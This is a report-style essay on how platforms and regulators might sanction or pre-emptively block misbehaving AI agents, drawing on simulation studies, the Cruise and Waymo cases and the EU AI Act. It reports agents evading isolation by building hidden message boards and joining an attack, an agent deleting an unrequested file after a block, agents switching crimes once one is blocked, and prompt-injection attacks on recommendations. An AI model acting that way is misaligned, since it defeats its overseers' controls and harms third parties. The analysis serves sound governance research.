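| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | None of the above | A penalty and an audit |

The institution first checks whether a rule applied and whether the agent broke it. If information is missing, the institution tries to obtain it before continuing. It then compares the agent's reasons with logs, sensor data and witness reports. If this evidence supports a justification and its policy permits a waiver, the institution waives the penalty. Otherwise it assigns the violation to one of the remaining kinds, with direct violation as the default.

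In the database example, a crash would lead to quarantine and a bug report. If the logs confirmed the damaged table, the platform would lift the limit without a penalty. If the evidence supported neither explanation, the agent would move up the ladder.

Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested their scheme, and they assume that the institution makes no mistakes. By default, an agent that offers no excuse counts as a direct violator, which is a particular problem for broken agents because a crashed agent may be unable to offer one. Language models can write a plausible justification for almost anything, so the institution has to rely much more on the logs than on the agent's explanations.

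An abuser could also fool Johnson's test by adding random errors to its output. But every category comes with some restriction, so mistaking the abuser's motive would do less damage. Quarantine would still reduce its influence, and the deadline would eventually put it on the ladder.

### Throttling compared with an immediate ban

Suppose an agent performs 1,000 harmful actions an hour on a platform that reviews its behaviour hourly. The platform could cut the agent's rate by a factor of ten after each bad hour and ban it after the fourth, or it could ban it after the first.

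| Hour | Harmful actions, throttling | Harmful actions, immediate ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1,111 | 1,000 |

Throttling allows only 111 more harmful actions than the ban, because the first cut slows the agent by 90%. Adding a warning before that cut would give the agent another hour at full speed and raise the total to 2,111. The warning would add nine times as many harmful actions as all the later steps combined.

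Suppose the platform has made a mistake, and the agent was performing 1,000 useful actions an hour. Throttling prevents 900 of them in the first hour, and the platform lifts the limit if no new accusation arrives in that time. A ban lasts until somebody reviews it. If that takes three days, the ban prevents 72,000 useful actions, which is 71,100 more than the ladder does.

Let $q$ be the share of accused agents that are sound, and let one harmful action do as much damage as $k$ useful actions do good. Throttling is the better policy if

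$$71{,}100\,q > 111\,k\,(1-q)$$

The table gives the share of sound agents above which throttling is better than banning. The last column assumes that the platform reviews bans within an hour, which reduces the useful actions saved per sound agent from 71,100 to 100.

| Damage from one harmful action, in useful actions | Review takes three days | Review takes one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 53% |
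| 100 | 14% | 99.1% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 99.9% |

Throttling is clearly better when reviews are slow and each harmful action is minor. When reviews are fast, a ban is usually better, because a rate limit this tight stops nearly as much good work as a ban does. A platform that can review bans within an hour therefore has much less need for graduated sanctions.

### Why start low?

If penalties serve only to limit harm, it isn't obvious why the first one should be light. A complete ban limits harm most.

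The best reason to escalate penalties that only contain agents is uncertainty about which agents are faulty. Suppose one agent in 100 is faulty, and monitors accuse a faulty agent in 50% of hours and a sound one in 2%. After one accusation, the chance that the agent is faulty is only about 20%, so a ban at that point would fall on a sound agent about four times out of five. The chance rises to 86% after a second accusation and 99% after a third. Because each accusation is further evidence about whether an agent is faulty, it makes sense to escalate penalties based on its record even if no agent ever responds to them.

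This argument depends on the quality of the evidence. A complete log of an agent deleting other users' files may justify a ban after one offence, but repeated accusations from one faulty detector add little evidence. Throttling also gives monitors fewer actions to judge, so an agent limited to one action an hour might seem trustworthy for a long time.

The value of an agent's work is a weaker reason to start with light penalties, but a good reason to restrict agents selectively. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes an operation called "narrow", which lets an agent continue its task with fewer capabilities. An agent that misuses a payment tool could lose that tool and still read documents.

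*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured what such selectivity saves. In one test, a corrupted device schedule misled a smart-home assistant into sending faulty commands to a lamp. A separate agent controlled other devices and never read the schedule. The table shows average results when an alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

| Response | Faulty lamp commands | Answers based on corrupted data | Commands from the unaffected agent |
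|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Quarantine everything the fault reached | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Revoke only the assistant's device access | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the source did nothing, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Both targeted responses stopped the lamp commands and left the unaffected agent alone. Revoking only device access also let the assistant keep answering questions, but nearly all its answers drew on the corrupted data. The researchers had classed these answers as not needing protection. If wrong answers mattered, full quarantine would be better. In other tests, where a fault had spread widely, the selective method preserved 46 percentage points more healthy work than full quarantine.

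These restrictions depend on which actions the fault can affect, so they don't need to start low or grow with an agent's record. Zhan and colleagues assume that agents don't actively try to evade the controls, and an incident they cite from July 2026 shows why that assumption matters. During internal security tests at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work in isolation used a shared software repository as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. Around 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

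The third possible reason is time for repair, which supports reversible restrictions more than light ones. An operator can fix a broken agent while it is fully suspended, but the agent needs to be able to get its permissions back afterwards, and some designs make this hard. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), the automatic controls can tighten an agent's limits or stop it, but only the operator can loosen the restrictions. This is cautious, but a mistaken restriction then lasts until a person deals with it, as with the three-day ban above.

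Containment alone therefore gives little reason to start with only a warning. A warning can still limit the damage if the operator is attentive. In the throttling example, if the operator fixed the agent within five minutes of a warning, the agent would take about 83 more harmful actions, fewer than the 111 that the full ladder allows. If the operator slept through the warning for eight hours, the agent would take 8,000. If the platform imposes the first rate limit when it sends the warning, those figures fall to about 8 and 800.

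## The view that harmful actions should be blocked in advance

Rate limits and suspensions start only after an agent has broken a rule, which is too late if its first violation deletes a database. On the prevention view, designers should instead use software to refuse harmful actions before they take effect, which village guards could rarely do. Designers would then need punishment only for harms that no program can recognise in advance.

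*Before the Tool Call* (2026) argues on engineering grounds for a separate check that authorises each action before it runs, because this avoids two problems with relying on training. Training makes a model less likely to misbehave but doesn't guarantee any single output, and changing a policy that was trained into a model means retraining it.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues add that an operator's controls on its own agent give other parties little assurance, because the operator can switch them off. Their software, CoordX, therefore lets every party check every action. Each action is a signed entry in a shared record, and a short document called a type sets out which entries count. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) gives the example of a document that several people must approve in a set order. If somebody signs out of turn, the entry stays in the record, but each party's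 software applies the same rule and ignores the entry.

### A town of Grok agents

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared prevention with punishment in CoordX World, their rebuilt version of the simulated town Emergence World. Fortune (2026) reported that in the original, a town run by xAI's model Grok recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days, while a town run by Claude had no crime. Hyland-Wood's team chose Grok as the hardest case but had to use a different version because xAI had retired the one used in Emergence World.

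Ten agents, each with its own personality profile, lived in a town of 25 places. Every game hour, each agent took a turn using 39 tools for things like moving, talking, working and voting. Four of the tools were crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Agents needed energy to stay alive and worked to earn the credits to buy it. Crimes raised an agent's Influence score, which affected its pay from the second study on.

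In the first study, a strict version of the enforcement software blocked all four crime tools. It refused 87 attempts over three runs, and no crimes occurred. Towns without enforcement averaged 12.3 crimes per run. Towns where the software kept a signed record of every action but refused nothing averaged 8.7. The two averages are not clearly different, because individual runs ranged from 0 to 33 crimes.

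The design guaranteed zero crimes, because a crime counted only if the software ran it, and the strict type never ran one. The result therefore confirms that the software worked, but it is little evidence of how agents behave. Survival is a more informative measure, and one of the three strict towns did not survive because most of its agents ran out of energy. After the researchers changed the recharging rules, strict prevention was the only condition that was stable in all five runs of the second study. But stability was defined partly as keeping crime within a set limit, which strict towns did automatically.

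The second study added sanctions. A victim or witness could report a crime, and the offender lost Influence if the report was proven. In one version, proof depended on witnesses, and the chance of success matched the New South Wales police clear-up rate for that crime, for example 48.6% for intimidation. In the other, the signed record proved every report of a real crime. The table gives totals over five runs of three game days each.

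| Condition | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 | 191 |
| Sanctions with witness proof | 249 | 18 | 267 |
| Sanctions with signed proof | 251 | 9 | 260 |
| Strict prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anchor is an agent instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". Under sanctions it committed more crimes, while the other nine agents committed fewer. It is hard to attribute either change to the sanctions, because so few were imposed. Agents could report a crime only by walking to the police station, and they reported 43 of the 267 crimes under witness proof and 11 of the 260 under signed proof.

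### Why crime still paid

In the third study, agents could file a report from anywhere, and the share of crimes they reported rose to about a third. These totals cover five runs of two game days for each kind of proof:

| | Witness proof | Signed proof |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Proven reports, each with a sanction | 21 | 36 |
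| Sanctions followed by another crime from the same agent | 18 | 31 |

After a sanction, agents typically offended again on their next turn, a median of one game hour later. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Eight sanctions were not followed by another crime, but seven of those came in the last two hours of a run, which left little time for another.

The other nine agents did commit fewer crimes when proof was certain, 11 compared with 28. But agents in the towns with signed proof read that a reported crime "is always proven", while the others read only that it might be, so the announcement may have reduced crime rather than the proof itself. Witness proof may have had no effect. Under it, the nine agents committed 2.8 crimes per game day, compared with 2.6 in the second study's towns without enforcement, though comparisons between the studies are rough.

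Hyland-Wood and colleagues offer a simple calculation to explain why sanctions failed. An intimidation gained the offender 80 Influence, and a proven report cost it 210. With a third of crimes reported and certain proof, the expected cost was

$$0.33 \times 210 \approx 69$$

which is less than the gain. With witness proof, the expected cost was only about 34. To cancel the gain, the penalty would have had to be about $80/0.33 \approx 240$ with certain proof and about $80/(0.33 \times 0.486) \approx 500$ with witness proof.

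A light first penalty would deter even less. Suppose the town had used a ladder that started with a warning and rose to a fine of 480:

| Penalty for the next proven offence | Expected cost, certain proof | Expected cost, witness proof |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 40 | 19 |
| 240 | 79 | 38 |
| 480 | 158 | 77 |

An offender that considers only its next crime would keep gaining, or at least break even, until it faced the fine of 480. With certain proof, it would commit about nine crimes before then. With witness proof, it would still gain slightly even with a fine of 480. If agents had reported 38% of crimes instead of 33%, the existing penalty of 210 would have been enough with certain proof.

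This calculation assumes that agents committed crimes to gain Influence, which is doubtful. In the second study, the researchers turned off the effects of Influence in some runs. Compared with matching runs, crime was lower in three cases and higher in the other three. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict, not as a loss. If Anchor wasn't seeking Influence, a fine in Influence of any size was unlikely to stop it.

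### Sanctions without a ladder

The studies tested sanctions but not graduated ones. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe no penalty that grew with an agent's record, and their sanction conditions differed only in how certain the proof was.

The studies don't describe a suspension for offenders either, which matters because Anchor committed 86% of the crimes in the third study. With signed proof, each run produced about seven sanctions, nearly all for Anchor. If these were spread evenly over the run, a ladder that expelled an agent on its fourth proven offence would have removed Anchor a little over halfway through an average run. With witness proof, the expulsion would have come close to the end. The studies therefore show that prevention worked better than a fine that the main offender ignored, but they don't compare prevention with containment.

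The paper also reports retaliation. In the second study's two sanction conditions, offenders committed 28 and 33 crimes against agents who had reported them, counting only crimes after the reports were proven. In the third study's, they committed 15 and 17. These made up 10% to 14% of all crimes in each condition. An offender choosing victims at random from the nine other agents would commit about 11% of its crimes against each, so the counts alone don't establish revenge. But Anchor's tendency to seek conflict makes revenge plausible, and prevention has the advantage of not needing anyone to report.

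All the studies were also limited to one model and three to five runs per condition, and results varied widely between runs. In the second study, towns with signed proof had from 2 to 123 crimes. Two of the researchers designed the CoordX protocol and all three designed its type system, so they had an interest in the result. To reduce the risk of bias, they registered their hypotheses in advance, reported every run and published their code and data.

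### A dishonest host

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action, so an ordinary central server could have done the same job as CoordX. The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations and let Anchor's organisation host the town.

An honest host prevented all crime. In other runs, the researchers scripted the host to cheat by letting its own agents commit crimes, deleting those crimes from the log and regularly filing false reports against the other organisations' agents. Anchor then committed 71 crimes, and the host upheld none of the 42 genuine complaints and all 55 false ones. Without a host, each organisation ran its own check, and an action took effect only if every organisation other than the agent's own accepted it. The same cheating then produced no crimes and no false convictions.

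The victims kept reporting and didn't strike back, although the researchers had expected them to give up or retaliate. The two honest organisations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, but none ever succeeded. They could also propose removing an agent from the town, but nobody used this power against the cheating organisation. A platform therefore can't count on agents like these to notice that its enforcement is corrupt.

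The success of the shared record followed from its rules, as did the zero crimes under strict prevention. The cheating organisation also never tried refusing other agents' lawful actions. A single refusal was enough to stop an action, so the organisation could have kept its rivals from acting at all. The other organisations could have shown that the refusals were wrong, but the actions still would not have run.

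### Prevention in markets and games

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared prevention with several kinds of punishment, including an escalating ladder. Eighteen agents run by the model DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so they had to barter. An agent could cheat by taking the goods on offer and delivering nothing. Over 200 rounds, 16 "trolls", simple programs that always cheated, joined in three waves. The table shows how much honest agents gained on average.

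| Arrangement | How it deals with cheating | Rounds 1–50, no trolls | Rounds 151–200, 16 trolls | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides ask | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Rewiring | Agents cut ties with cheats | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Ladder | Warning, three rising fines, suspension | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents warn each other | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
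| Contracts | A cheat pays the victim an agreed penalty | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a trust score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | A victim pays a fee to complain | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen conclude that prevention works better than punishment. Mediation supports this, since neither side can cheat once both have handed a trade to the mediator. But the ladder, which they adapted from the market experiment in *Institutional AI*, did better than communication alone and spread the gains most evenly. The punishments that did badly were the ones agents had to pay for themselves. Agents preferred to leave policing to others, which is the problem Elster raised about villages. The results may therefore depend more on who pays for enforcement than on punishment itself.

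The ladder's advantage also appeared only after the trolls arrived. Before that, it scored exactly the same as communication alone, and by the last 50 rounds it was 13% ahead. The trolls could not respond to a penalty, so the ladder most likely worked through containment, with suspensions keeping them out of the market for a few rounds at a time.

However, Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once. In a later test of mediation, they replaced the simple trolls with ones run by a language model and instructed to do damage, and honest agents ended up 14% better off. If chance can produce differences that large, the ladder's overall lead of 7% over communication alone is weak evidence, though mediation's lead of 29% is harder to dismiss.

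*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six language models on four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. On a scale from 0 (everyone acts selfishly) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 when nothing supported cooperation. Contracts raised this to 0.80, mediation to 0.70 and repeated play with the same partner to 0.59. Reputation raised it to only 0.23 to 0.32.

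Players could always refuse these arrangements and act as before, so none of them is prevention in the strict sense. Contracts attach payments to actions, much as fines do. They performed best in *CoopEval* but did worse than communication alone in the marketplace, where agents signed relatively few and broke 21% of those that came due. Mediation did well in both, so the two experiments support giving agents a safe way to cooperate more strongly than they support forbidding actions outright. *CoopEval* did not test escalating penalties.

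### What a rule cannot block

The main objection to prevention is that someone must specify the violation beforehand. Researchers on rule-governed software agents made this point before language models. *Governing Governance* (2017) notes that a hard constraint may be impossible to build, and that emergencies can justify breaking a rule, as when a driver has to exceed the speed limit.

Prevention can work very well for rules about tools. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a system that turns a written policy into automatic checks on an agent's tool calls. In simulated customer service, among calls that changed something, such as a booking, the share that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a shop.

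The loss of legitimate work varied widely. In other tests, Yu and colleagues used policies that mostly stopped an agent from acting on any target the user had not named, to protect it from malicious instructions hidden in what it read. The table shows how many legitimate tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
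| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 90.5% | 14.3% |

A bank customer usually names the person to pay, but a Slack user might ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted. The agent then has to open a link the user never mentioned, and the rule treats this the same way as an attack.

Translating a policy into checks can also go wrong. In one early draft, the instruction to authenticate the user before any action blocked the tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never start. NOMOS catches errors like this, but a clause it misses is "silently unenforced", in the words of Yu and colleagues. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise warns that if a policy leaves out a condition, enforcement "cannot recover the missing intent". Checks on tool calls also don't cover what an agent says.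 In the travel tests, an attack meant only to make the agent recommend a particular place sometimes succeeded, because there was no tool call to refuse.

When a check blocks one action, agents may also switch to another. In one CoordX World run with a limited allowance for each crime, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. In one of the NOMOS tests, a user asked an agent to delete file 11, the software blocked the deletion, and the agent deleted file 1 instead, which nobody wanted. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological review of 18 AI incidents, found that removing opportunities fits the record better than classical deterrence does, but that blocking one route tends to lead to new ones.

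Shared limits are particularly hard to enforce in advance without a central host. *CoordX Types*, by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, explains that a rule can check an entry only against entries that came before it. Suppose 10 units of a shared quota remain and two agents each claim all 10 at the same moment. Neither claim builds on the other, so both pass the check. The type can then label the units "spent twice", but the group needs some remedy after the fact. A central server avoids this by handling claims one at a time, but then everyone has to trust whoever runs it. This gap in prevention is serious because quotas are among the most common rules for a common-pool resource.

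### Violation budgets

Prevention can be partial. In the first CoordX World study, some towns had a budget for each kind of crime, and the software refused further attempts once the budget ran out. The budgets were 1, 10, 30 or 100 times the number of crimes that ten Australians would typically suffer in three years. No run exceeded its budget. But at 30 times the Australian rate, the towns averaged 12.3 crimes per run, the same as with no enforcement, so a generous budget may prevent very little.

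Like a sanction ladder, a budget tolerates a few violations before it becomes strict. Its refusals work whether or not the offender learns anything. However, the whole town shared these budgets, so one agent could use up everybody's allowance. A separate budget for each agent would avoid that, but it would need a record that stays attached to the right agent.

Budgets can also reflect how much harm an action might do. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an action runs only if a cautious estimate of its harm fits within what remains of the agent's budget. Otherwise the software blocks it, substitutes a safer action or asks a person. With a budget of 100, an agent could make two deletions estimated at 40 each. The software would stop a third deletion, but the agent could still take actions estimated at 20 or less. *The Irreversibility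 Budget* (2026) applies a similar idea to a fleet of agents that share one budget. Its software assigns each action a risk score and deducts it from the budget before the action takes effect, so that a compromised model can't understate its own risk.

*RATION* (2026) describes software that always blocks a call that breaks an explicit rule. If an agent merely does more of something than a set threshold allows, the software holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half to avoid repeated interruptions. A threshold of 10 would become 15, then 22.5, and would pass 100 after six interventions. This is the reverse of a sanction ladder, since an agent that keeps exceeding the threshold is allowed to do more. It suits an honest agent with an unusually large task much better than an agent like Anchor.

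A platform could also combine prevention with graduated sanctions by counting refused attempts as violations. In the strict towns of the first two CoordX World studies, Anchor made 109 of the 124 attempts that the software refused, so its record would have grown quickly even though those attempts harmed no one. The checks would have to be accurate, though, because an honest agent working in Slack under the NOMOS rules would collect refusals just by doing its job.

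## The view that penalties belong on the people and firms behind agents

An AI agent loses nothing it would miss when its request is refused or its account is suspended. Its developer and operator have money, reputations and staff who remember past fines, so they resemble Ostrom's villagers much more than the agent does. On this view, escalating penalties make sense for developers and operators. Kottapalle similarly fined the owners of stray animals.

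### Why the usual remedies may fail on the agent

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) starts from an old problem in law and economics. Anyone who delegates work, to a lawyer or a chief executive for example, risks choosing somebody who knows more than they do and has different interests. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt doubts that any of them will work well on AI agents.

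Incentives depend on self-interest. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer could build an agent that did, but it would then have a reason to put its own finances ahead of its user's, which is the conflict that agency law tries to control. Kolt adds that agents often do harm because they lack competence, not motivation. For example, if a customer service agent misstates a company's policy because it doesn't know the policy, a fine wouldn't correct the error.

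Agents are hard to monitor because they can act faster, and in more places, than people can follow. Having a person check everything would also defeat the purpose of using an agent. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they may have the same faults as the agents they watch.

Enforcement normally means ending the relationship, imposing legal penalties or damaging the offender's reputation. Shutting down an agent can be expensive if a business depends on it. Legal penalties take away money or freedom, which agents don't value by default. A developer who made an agent value its freedom would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

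The simulated firms in *Institutional AI* divided the market less when they faced fines, which seems to contradict part of this argument. But those agents had instructions to make a profit. An operator can give an agent a goal that makes fines a deterrent, and can remove that goal by editing a prompt, so even this deterrence depends on the operator.

### Who should pay

Kolt proposes three principles for governing agents. Inclusivity means agents should serve interests beyond those of a single user, because an agent that is perfectly loyal to its user can still harm other people. Visibility means keeping logs of what agents do, labelling them with identifiers and giving outside auditors more access. Liability means making the people responsible for unsafe agents pay for the harm, to compensate victims and encourage more care.

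It is often unclear which people or firms are behind an agent. One company trains the model, another writes the agent software, and somebody else runs the agent. The law of agency tends to hold a principal responsible according to how much control they had. With AI agents, this could reward operators for failing to control their agents. Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

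These two criteria can favor different parties. In the TomWikiAssist episode, the operator could change the agent's code and instructions or switch it off. Anthropic could change how Claude tends to behave, but it probably couldn't have known what this agent was doing on Wikipedia. Anthropic was much better able to pay, however. A penalty meant to stop the next violation should have gone to the operator, while a victim seeking compensation would have preferred to sue Anthropic.

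Kolt also borrows a rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, that makes a principal liable for negligence in choosing, training, retaining or supervising an agent. Kolt doesn't propose a sanction ladder, but this rule gives a good reason for one. An operator whose agent misbehaves for the first time may have taken every sensible precaution. If the operator gets a warning and leaves the agent running unchanged, a second violation is much harder to excuse, because the operator can no longer claim not to have known about the problem. The warning is therefore useful even if the agent never sees it.

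### The enforcement pyramid

Business regulators have their own version of Ostrom's ladder. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, call it an enforcement pyramid, and they based it partly on Braithwaite's fieldwork with nursing home inspectors. Their example has six levels:

1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil fine
4. Criminal prosecution
5. A temporary shutdown or suspended licence
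6. Permanent loss of the licence

The pyramid is widest at the bottom because regulators settle most cases there. A regulator moves up when a company refuses to cooperate and back down when it starts to comply. McKean found something similar in the Japanese villages, where penalties grew mainly when the offender would not make amends.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator with only one drastic penalty is surprisingly weak. A regulator that can only take a television station off the air will almost never do so, and the station knows this. With a range of penalties, the regulator has one it can credibly use for each offence. It can also raise the penalty while a company delays. Otherwise, companies can often gain by holding out and negotiating a better deal.

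Another argument for penalising companies is that their employees may tell inspectors about problems. Braithwaite saw mine safety directors and nursing directors take inspectors aside and show them problems that head office had refused to pay to fix. They were more willing to talk to a friendly inspector than to a threatening one, but they needed the inspector to have real powers. Some people in a company already want to follow the rules, and the threat of a penalty helps them win arguments with their colleagues. It's hard to think of an equivalent inside a single agent.

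The pyramid has two weaknesses that matter for agents. Some offenders don't respond rationally to penalties, so Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to be able to incapacitate them, for example by revoking a licence, which is a form of containment for companies. Persuasion also fails with a profit-seeking offender whom the regulator will meet only once. That may be true of somebody who runs one agent from a throwaway account, unlike a large AI developer, which will deal with the same regulators for years.

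The evidence that the pyramid works is mixed. Van der Heijden (2020), in *Responsive regulation in practice*, screened 1,012 articles and found 30 that directly assessed how responsive regulation performed. They covered 24 separate examples, 19 of which used some form of escalation. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight examples and worse in six. In the other ten, the result depended heavily on how officials applied it, or there was no clear difference. In one of the successes, regulators in the Chinese province of Jiangsu reversed the pyramid, enforcing new energy rules strictly at first and relaxing once they knew which firms were willing to comply.

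Braithwaite's web page *responsive regulation* cites a more favourable review, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which combined 58 studies of corporate crime. Punitive sanctions alone had no significant deterrent effect. Inspection and other regulatory policies had some effect on companies, though not consistently, and combinations of several measures deterred both companies and individuals. These results support having more than one tool, but they provide little evidence about the order in which to use them, since a regulator could combine inspections, advice and fines without ever escalating.

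The attitudes of the people under the rules probably matter too. Gezelius (2019) argues in *Consequences of Tit‑for‑Tat Enforcement* that this approach is most likely to succeed where the law matches what the community already thinks is right. If most operators think it is fair to take data from a public website, a polite warning may not persuade many of them to stop.

### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars show what happens when a regulator penalises a company for the actions of its machines, although they are not language-model agents. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars without a driver and another to offer them to the public. The DMV can restrict or suspend either permit. It took actions of differing severity against Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026.

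| Date | Company | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Cruise | Several incidents, including a crash with a fire engine | The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed |
| October 2023 | Cruise | A car dragged a pedestrian | The DMV suspended both driverless permits |
| May 2026 | Waymo | Cars drove into freeway construction zones | Restrictions and corrective action |
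| November 2026 | Waymo | More cars did the same, and one tried to get around a police traffic break | The DMV barred driverless cars from freeways |

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. No penalty on the car could have addressed the misrepresentation, because it concerned what people at Cruise had told the regulator.

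Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and changed the software in all 950 cars so that they would stay in place after a similar crash. Its chief executive resigned. State and federal authorities later imposed fines totaling about $2.1 million, a tiny sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, although it also blamed the cost and growing competition.

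Waymo's case looks more like graduated sanctions. After its cars drove into construction zones in May 2026, the company accepted restrictions, paused freeway rides nationwide and made changes. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) links to a report that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to fix the problem. Freeway rides gradually returned from late July (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Then, on 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The DMV declared the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it six days later.

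*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the restriction applied to both of Waymo's driverless permits, but only on freeways. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on other roads, and it can keep testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can deal safely with construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This makes more sense than a 30-day suspension, because waiting wouldn't fix a car's inability to recognise a closed lane.

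Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas with freeway service, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority. Waymo may have wanted to protect its reputation, or may have recognised that the same software could fail in the same way in Arizona. Either way, a penalty in one state changed how the company's cars operated in three others, which a penalty on three individual cars would not have done.

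Software also makes a correction unusually powerful, because a driverless car company can send the same update to every car. When a Japanese village fined someone for cutting grass too early, the other villagers had to hear about it and draw their own conclusions. But a software update can reach every car and still not work. Waymo's changes after May evidently didn't solve the problem, even though the company had strong reasons to want them to.

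The problem of competence that Kolt raises about agents also applies to companies. A heavier penalty might persuade Waymo to assign more engineers to construction zones, but it can't guarantee that they will find the fault. The immediate benefit of the November bar was that it kept the cars away from the workers while Waymo tried again.

Penalising a whole fleet also has a downside. Waymo says that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. If that held on freeways, people driving the same distance would have between five and six injury crashes for each one involving a Waymo. Sataua reports that neither of the November incidents caused a collision or an injury. Barring the fleet could therefore increase injuries overall if passengers switch to ordinary taxis. But Bryan Reimer of MIT warns that Waymo keeps changing its software, so figures from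 older versions may not describe the current one. The cars could also be safer on average and still endanger construction workers if they have a particular weakness around construction sites.

The DMV had an easier job than most regulators of AI agents will have. Waymo develops the software and runs the cars, it needs a permit, and anyone can see whose car is in the wrong lane. A typical AI agent may have a different developer and operator, need no permit, and be hard to trace to whoever runs it.

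### The EU's fines

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many more kinds of AI. It caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized ones.

| Violation | Maximum fine | Company with €10 billion turnover | Small company with €2 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI for a banned purpose | 7% or €35 million | €700 million | €140,000 |
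| Breaking most other duties | 3% or €15 million | €300 million | €60,000 |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information | 1% or €7.5 million | €100 million | €20,000 |

These tiers are based on the seriousness of the violation, not on how many times a company has offended, so a first violation can in principle bring the maximum fine. The Act also lets member states use warnings and non-monetary measures, and requires authorities to consider how serious the violation was, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated. Although the Act doesn't lay out an enforcement pyramid, an authority could run something like one below these ceilings.

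The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a deployer, which is roughly what this report calls an operator. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, deployers have to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities. Breaches of these duties fall under the 3% tier.

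These duties suit graduated penalties because an authority can check whether an operator kept logs or suspended a faulty system without first working out why the agent acted as it did. Kolt points out that the Act can also place duties on anyone who substantially modifies certain systems, which makes it harder for an operator to change a model and then blame its developer. But an agent that floods a shared database with requests would usually not count as high-risk, so the deployer duties would not apply to its operator.

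### When nobody can be made to pay

A victim may not be able to show that anyone was at fault. The developer can blame the operator's instructions, the operator can blame the model, and both can say that nobody could have predicted the result. Kolt notes that American agency law usually limits liability to foreseeable harm, and doubts whether this limit suits agents that behave unpredictably.

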